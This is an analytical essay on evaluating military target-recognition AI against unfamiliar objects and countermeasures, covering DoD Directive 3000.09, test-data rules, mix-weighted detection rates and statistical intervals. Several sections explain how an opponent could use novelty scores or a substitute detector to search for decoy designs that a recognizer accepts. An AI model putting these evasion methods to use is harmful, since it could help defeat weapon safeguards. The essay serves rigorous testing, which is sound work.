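The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) calls for tests that provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, but not recognizers on unarmed reconnaissance drones.

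The Department of Defense's 2012 version required weapons to work against adaptive adversaries but didn't mention countermeasures in that clause. The newer wording is more specific about what opponents may do, but Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, pointed out that tests once had to "ensure" this performance and now only have to provide sufficient confidence in it. The weaker requirement is more realistic for tests of unknowns, since testing on a finite set of vehicles can't guarantee how a recognizer will handle the next one.

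The phrase "realistic and practicable" also helps keep testing from becoming endless by limiting it to countermeasures that an opponent could plausibly use. The directive's glossary doesn't define the phrase, so someone still has to judge whether, say, a tank under a metal shed is realistic. The glossary lists decoys, spoofing and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure. It also states that minimizing failures does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target, which rules out a recognizer that rejects everything.

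Some of the directive's rules apply after the first test. An autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its intended targets or the expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers them. Testers must also confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the software with new data. Reprogramming would help with something like the turtle tank, which testers could easily have failed to foresee.

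Yu reports that a Chinese military university's laboratory cut the time to develop and deploy its radar recognizers for ships from eight or nine months to a week, and eventually to a few hours, which suggests how fast such updates could be. But Yu warns that developers rarely update recognition software after they deliver it. The review is an engineer's assessment, not a statement of Chinese policy. In it, Yu argues that deception, interference and changing environments make it hard for methods built on limited training samples to meet practical needs, and calls the testing of recognizers immature.

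A newer text may already have replaced the 2023 wording of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a separate proposal to write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing.

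The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, gives more detailed guidance on test data. It divides the data into four sets. Developers train the model on the first, tune it on the second, and share the third, an ordinary test set, with the testers. Only the testers have access to the fourth, the independent test set, which must not share any instance with the other three.

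The independent set has to use existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, and include examples both like and unlike the training data. The images may be real, synthetic or both, and the set should grow over time. Live-fire testing must also cover evasion, which the manual defines as a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive an AI system.

These rules partly address the argument. Sealed data limits the developers' influence, planning scenarios can bring in intelligence about an opponent, and a growing set lets testers add vehicles as they appear at the front. But the manual doesn't specify which unfamiliar objects to include. A test centre might comply by adding a bulldozer, a bus and some corrupted images, all of which could be easy to reject. The ban on shared instances doesn't clearly exclude shared vehicle types, so a new image of a T-72 could qualify even if developers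 had trained on T-72s.

The manual also requires testers to define what makes a test adequate. It suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data and how closely they represent the system's operating environment. A test of unknowns needs both measures. Photographs of household objects would be very unlike the training data, but also very unlike a battlefield. An unfamiliar launcher on a well-known hull might be close to both, so a test centre that looked only for differences from the training data could leave it out.

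## How the choice of unknowns changes the measured detection rate

A test with chosen unknowns can overstate or understate how often a recognizer will reject unfamiliar objects in the field. The error depends on how well the recognizer rejects each kind of unknown, and on how common each kind is in the test and in the field.

### The detection rate as a weighted sum

Testers usually combine several kinds of unknown and report one detection rate. If kind k makes up a share w_k of the unknown images, and the recognizer rejects a share r_k of that kind, the overall rate is

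R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

A hypothetical recognizer with a fixed threshold rejects 98% of unknowns unlike anything in its library, 85% of intermediate ones and 40% of those similar to a library target. The table shows its overall rejection rate for three mixes of these unknowns.

| Mix of unknowns | Unlike | Intermediate | Near | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 60% | 30% | 10% | 88% |
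| Adversary's vehicles | 10% | 30% | 60% | 59% |
| Ordinary traffic | 90% | 8% | 2% | 96% |

The adversary's mix replaces half of the images in the developer's mix. The recognizer rejects 98% of the images removed but only 40% of those added, so the overall rate falls by 0.5 × 58 = 29 points. The bias can also go in the other direction, since the developer's test understates performance on ordinary traffic by about 8 points. If the recognizer rejected all three kinds of image equally often, the mix would make no difference.

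*Definitions and Performance Measures* similarly points out that a pooled accuracy figure for naming targets assumes that the proportions in the test match those in the population of interest. Testers can avoid this assumption only by not pooling the results. The chapter recommends reporting the assumed proportions with the score.

In the example, no mix of the three kinds can have an overall rate below 40%, the rate for near unknowns. This limit applies only to the kinds in the test, and an inflatable tank that the recognizer rejects 10% of the time might belong to none of them. The limit can also fail within a kind. If the near group consists of two tanks in equal numbers, one rejected 70% of the time and the other 10%, the rate falls to 10% when an opponent fields only the second.

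The gap between test and field therefore has two parts. With primes for the field values,

R − R′ = Σ (w_k − w′_k) r_k + Σ w′_k (r_k − r′_k)

Suppose the adversary uses the mix in the table, but its near vehicles are harder to reject than the test's, and the recognizer rejects only 25% of them. The field rate is then 50%, which is 38 points below the developer's figure. The different mix accounts for 29 points and the harder near vehicles for the other nine. Readers who know the rate for each kind can correct for the mix by substituting their own, but testers need new vehicles to correct for the difference in difficulty.

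### How the mix affects the best threshold

The best rejection threshold also depends on the mix. Good measurements of this come from biology. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies software that estimates how common each kind of plankton is in a water sample. Real samples also contain organisms and debris outside the software's categories.

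The main data set has 22,753 images in 20 categories. The researchers trained a classifier on ten categories and used the other ten, including bubbles and fibres, as unknowns. They then assembled artificial samples of 500 from the stored images. In the controlled samples, unknowns made up 0, 10, 20 or 40% of the images. The researchers also varied the samples' contents, for example by making one category 75% of the known organisms or by drawing all the unknowns from debris.

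They scored each sample by how far the estimated shares were from the true ones, counting all unknowns as one group:

distortion = ½ Σ |estimated share − true share|

If a sample contains 60% of one organism, 20% of another and 20% unknowns, and the software reports 65%, 25% and 10%, the distortion is 0.10. The table gives the average distortion for the simple softmax score under different ways of setting the threshold.

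| How the researchers set the threshold | Average distortion |
|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known images | 0.135 |
| Reject 95% of unknown images | 0.695 |
| Minimize distortion on separate tuning samples | 0.119 |
| Minimize distortion on the test samples (best possible) | 0.117 |

The threshold that rejected the most unknowns gave by far the worst estimates, because it also rejected most of the known organisms. Tuning on artificial samples helped on this data set and on a second one, where distortion fell from 0.154 to 0.142, but it made almost no difference on a third.

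The tuned threshold did not transfer well when the tuning samples had a different mix from the test samples. In one comparison, unknowns made up 10% of the tuning samples but 71% of the test samples, where a single withheld organism was the most common category.

The study also shows why testers should measure the rate for each kind of unknown instead of guessing it. On the main data set, the classifier gave more than 90% confidence to 24% of the unfamiliar organisms but to 57% of the bubbles and fibres. A person would probably have put the bubbles and fibres in the "unlike" group and expected them to be easier to reject.

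Vehicle testers can recombine stored results in the same way without collecting new images. At a threshold of 60, the hypothetical T-72 recognizer from the section on near variants accepted 95% of new images of its training tank and rejected about 74% of unknowns. At a threshold of 40, it accepted 85% and rejected 88%. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 objects.

| Share of unknowns | Threshold | Knowns rejected | Unknowns accepted | Total errors |
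|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 26 | 71 |
| 10% | 40 | 135 | 12 | 147 |
| 70% | 60 | 15 | 182 | 197 |
| 70% | 40 | 45 | 84 | 129 |

The higher threshold is better when unknowns are rare. If both errors are equally bad, the lower one becomes better once more than about 40% of the objects are unknown. A drone unit that moves from an evacuated front line to a busy town may therefore need a different threshold, even with the same recognizer and targets.

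The distortion measure is poorly suited to weapons because it compares only totals, so errors can cancel out. If a recognizer rejects a real T-72 and calls a bus a T-72, its count of T-72s is correct and the distortion is zero, but the bus may be fired on. Military testers should count the two kinds of error separately.

### When an opponent picks the design

An army that wants to fool a recognizer can try several designs and keep the one that works best. Suppose the recognizer detects a fifth of the feasible designs less than half the time. If an opponent draws m designs independently, the chance that at least one of them is such a design is

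1 − 0.8^m

This comes to 49% for three designs, 67% for five, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty. A tester who drew the same ten designs would report their average detection rate, while the opponent would field the one detected least often.

The calculation assumes the designs are independent. Ten versions of one inflatable tank that differ only in their paint would probably all succeed or all fail against a radar, and the chance would stay near 20%. However, an opponent can also combine changes that testers have only tried separately. *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation* (Higdon, 2001), a US Air Force thesis, describes a common practice of changing one factor at a time from a baseline, so testers rarely see complex combinations. Seven possible changes to a vehicle give 128 combinations, and one-at-a-time testing covers eight of them, including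 the baseline.

Even if one of the ten designs is good, the opponent has to find out which one. Picking one of the ten at random gives the same 20% chance as building only one. To do better, the opponent needs feedback from the recognizer, such as its novelty scores or accept-or-reject decisions, or access to a similar recognizer.

Twenty clear decisions per design would often be enough to distinguish a design that the recognizer rejects 40% of the time from one that it rejects 80% of the time. It would reject the first about eight times and the second about sixteen, with a standard deviation of about two in each case. But decisions are seldom clear on the battlefield. If nobody attacks a decoy, the recognizer may have rejected it, the pre-screener may have missed it, or a commander may have had a better target.

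An opponent would learn more from confidence values. In Chen and colleagues' study of lookalike photographs, a classifier using the softmax score wrongly accepted 16.3% of unknown birds, but 44.2% of those to which it gave at least 90% confidence. An opponent who could read these values and used only birds from the high-confidence group would have cut the detection rate from 84% to 56%.

The result for aircraft was worse. The classifier accepted 87% of the unknown aircraft in the confident group, even though its threshold rejected nearly half of the known aircraft.

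A decoy works best when the recognizer fails to flag it as unknown, but an army hiding launchers might prefer designs that the recognizer rejects. An opponent's choice of designs is therefore most likely to lower the detection rate for decoys.

### Searching for the worst unknowns

Testers can imitate this kind of opponent by searching for unknowns that the recognizer accepts. Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for this, Evaluation-via-Generation, in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*. Their known images were the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and one set of unknowns showed house numbers. Several detectors already scored almost perfectly on this pair.

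The researchers used generators, each of which turns a short list of numbers, z, into an image g(z). One generator rotated, shifted, scaled and slanted existing pictures of house numbers, and another changed their brightness and colour. The third was a GAN that produced new house numbers from 64 input values. The search looked for the z whose image had the lowest novelty score:

1. Start from a random z and compute the novelty score of its image.
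2. Change z slightly and compute the new score.
3. Keep the change if the score falls. If the score rises by Δ, keep the change with probability exp(−Δ/T), so that the search can get out of dead ends. T controls how often this happens.
4. After 2,000 steps, save the image with the lowest score.

The search ran 5,000 times for each detector and generator, using only the detector's score. The table gives AUROC for three of the detectors.

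| Detector | Original house numbers | Rotated, shifted, scaled or slanted | Recoloured | Newly generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |

CSI combines several novelty measures in a feature space learned without labels, and Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to be less confident on extra unknowns. On the original images, the three detectors performed almost equally well. After the search, the Mahalanobis detector usually scored the generated house numbers as more familiar than real known images, although its developers' method had used 1,000 house numbers to set some of its weights.

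Each image is the worst of about 2,000 tries, so these figures do not estimate performance in service. They are more useful for comparing detectors and for finding out how many known images a very cautious threshold would reject. To reject even the worst generated house number, CSI would also have to reject about 31% of the known images, and Outlier Exposure about 82%.

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether images that fooled one detector would fool the others. The images transferred best between detectors built on similar principles. CSI and Outlier Exposure, which are built differently, each detected the images on which the other did worst. An opponent without a copy of the recognizer could therefore use a substitute to find images that fool it, but the substitute would have to resemble the real one. Some detectors trained to resist tiny changes to pixels still did badly on rotated images,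 so a defence against one kind of alteration may not help against another.

For vehicles, testers could replace the GAN with an adjustable 3D model and a radar simulator. The numbers in z would set features such as the height of a cage, the position of the fuel drums or the shape of a decoy's hull. Engineers would have to restrict z to values that produce shapes an army could build and use.

The search would also need to look for designs with a low rejection rate averaged over many angles, because a vehicle crew can't control the angle from which a radar will see the vehicle. The original method looks for a single image. At the speed reported for the Salsa simulator, the 10 million images in a search of the original size would take about 54 hours on one graphics card. With 72 angles per design, those images would cover about 139,000 designs. The real time would be longer, since Salsa's figure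 comes from ten fixed vehicle models.

Some of the designs found this way would exploit errors in the simulator instead of weaknesses in the recognizer. Testers could check by building the few designs the recognizer handles worst and measuring them with a real radar, which is affordable for inflatable decoys but much less so for launchers.

People still have to decide what the generator can produce. A generator trained on house numbers will not produce a face, and an adjustable tank model will not produce a new kind of launcher. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that even a detector with a perfect result might miss other outliers.

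### Counting vehicles instead of images

Even with the right mix, a few test vehicles may not represent others of their kind. Suppose a tester has 250 images of each of five unknown classes, and the recognizer rejects 98, 95, 90, 70 and 42% of the images in the respective classes, for an average of 79%.

Testers often calculate the uncertainty as if each of the 1,250 images were an independent trial. Higdon describes such binomial intervals as the usual choice in ATR evaluations. The standard error is

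√(0.79 × 0.21 / 1,250) = 0.0115

and the 95% interval runs from about 77 to 81%.

This interval is reasonable for new images of the same five vehicles. For other vehicles, the sample is the five class rates, which have a standard deviation of 23.4 points, so the standard error of their average is 23.4/√5 = 10.5 points. With five values, the t-distribution gives a multiplier of 2.78, and the interval is 79 ± 29, or about 50 to 100% when capped at 100%. This wider interval is only a rough guide, because the method assumes that class rates follow a bell curve, which is doubtful when several are close to 100%.

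More images of the same vehicles would hardly narrow it. The 1,250 images give about as much information about the average over all vehicles of this kind as 15 independent images would.

*New Report*, a 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards institute, draws the same distinction for tests of language models, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of the second have wider uncertainty intervals, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. Similarly, one recognizer could score clearly higher than another on five test vehicles without giving much reason to expect the same result on the next five.

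Clustered standard errors can account for images that come in groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends them for related test questions. They count each group as one observation if all its results agree, and count every result separately if the results are unrelated. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026), a software study, grouping lines of code by project made the confidence intervals 2.4 to 19 times as wide.

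Even the interval of 77 to 81% is probably too narrow for radar images. Shaya notes that chips of the same vehicle at neighbouring aspect angles are near-duplicates, so 250 images of one tank contain much less information than 250 independent ones.

### How many classes would be enough?

A tester may want to show that serious failures are rare, instead of estimating the average. Say a class passes if the recognizer rejects at least 80% of its images. If 5% of all classes would fail, the chance that n randomly drawn classes all pass is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. If 59 randomly drawn classes all pass, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all classes would fail. With one failure, the same claim requires 93 classes.

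Smaller tests leave much more room for failures.

| Classes tested, all passing | Share of failing classes that the test can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 12 | up to 22% |
| 40 | up to 7% |
| 59 | up to 5% |

The first row corresponds to the popular MSTAR split with three withheld types. A recognizer that passed on all three could still fail on more than half of all other types.

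None of the public vehicle radar sets mentioned so far has 59 types to withhold. ATRNet-STAR, the largest public set that Shaya knows of, has 40, and some of those have to serve as the library. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists 13 types for another measured set, Gotcha, and 14 for the simulated set SARSIM. Combining the sets would give more types but would also introduce the overlaps and sensor differences described earlier.

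Collecting 59 types would still not justify the claim unless the tester drew them at random, and nobody has a complete list of vehicles to draw from. *Definitions and Performance Measures* states that results are statistically justifiable only if the training and test data are random samples from the same population. Testers deliberately break this condition when they test on unknowns. The chapter also notes that confidence bounds on ATR results usually lack the rigorous statistical model needed to justify them.

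A random draw would also be the wrong model for an opponent who selects designs. Suppose 4% of feasible designs defeat the recognizer, so it meets the 5% standard. If an opponent tries 100 independent designs, there is still a 98% chance that at least one works. A low failure rate is more reassuring for civilian traffic, since manufacturers don't design civilian vehicles to fool recognizers.

### A model results table

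Some researchers already report part of what a reader needs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) divides its unknowns into near, far, extreme and synthetic groups. *GHOST* (2025) notes that few researchers have examined how accuracy varies between known classes, and reports the variation as well as the average. The Air Force terminology in *Definitions and Performance Measures* calls confusers that cause an outsized share of errors "bad actors", and a results table should identify them.

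The table below shows how a tester might report results for the invented recognizer from the start of this section. All rows use the same threshold, which the tester set before the test using separate images of library vehicles. Each average weights every class or vehicle equally.

| Kind of object | Classes or vehicles | Correct answer | Average correct | Worst result | Who chose them, and when |
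|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library vehicles, new images | 7 | Accept | 95% | 90% | Test centre, before training |
| Modified library vehicles | 5 | Accept | 78% | 55%, tank with a cage | Test centre, after software delivery |
| Unlike unknowns | 6 | Reject | 98% | 94%, bus | Developer, before training |
| Intermediate unknowns | 5 | Reject | 85% | 66%, howitzer | Test centre, after software delivery |
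| Near unknowns | 4 | Reject | 40% | 12%, foreign tank | Outside analysts, after software delivery |
| Decoy found by search | 1, from 200 designs | Reject | 9% | 9% | Test centre, using novelty scores |

The row for modified vehicles shows the downside of strict rejection. The row for the decoy should state how many designs the tester tried, since a longer search would probably find one with a worse result. Any average should exclude this row because the tester picked the decoy for its bad result.

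The last column lets readers judge how much influence the developer had. Here the developer chose the easiest group before training, so the 98% is less trustworthy than the other figures. The number of classes shows how far each average might generalize. If the four near unknowns scored 12, 35, 48 and 65%, the 95% interval for their average would run from about 4 to 76%, no matter how many images the tester used.

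If a user needs a single number, the tester can add one below the table and state the mix used to calculate it, such as "88% for a mix of 60% unlike, 30% intermediate and 10% near unknowns". A user who expects a different mix can then recalculate the number.

Publishing the full table could help an opponent, since it identifies the vehicles that the recognizer handles worst. A test centre can give the full table to the recognizer's users and developers and remove the names of the worst classes from the public version. The public version should still include the worst rates, because a group of vehicles can average 85% even when one of them scores only 66%.
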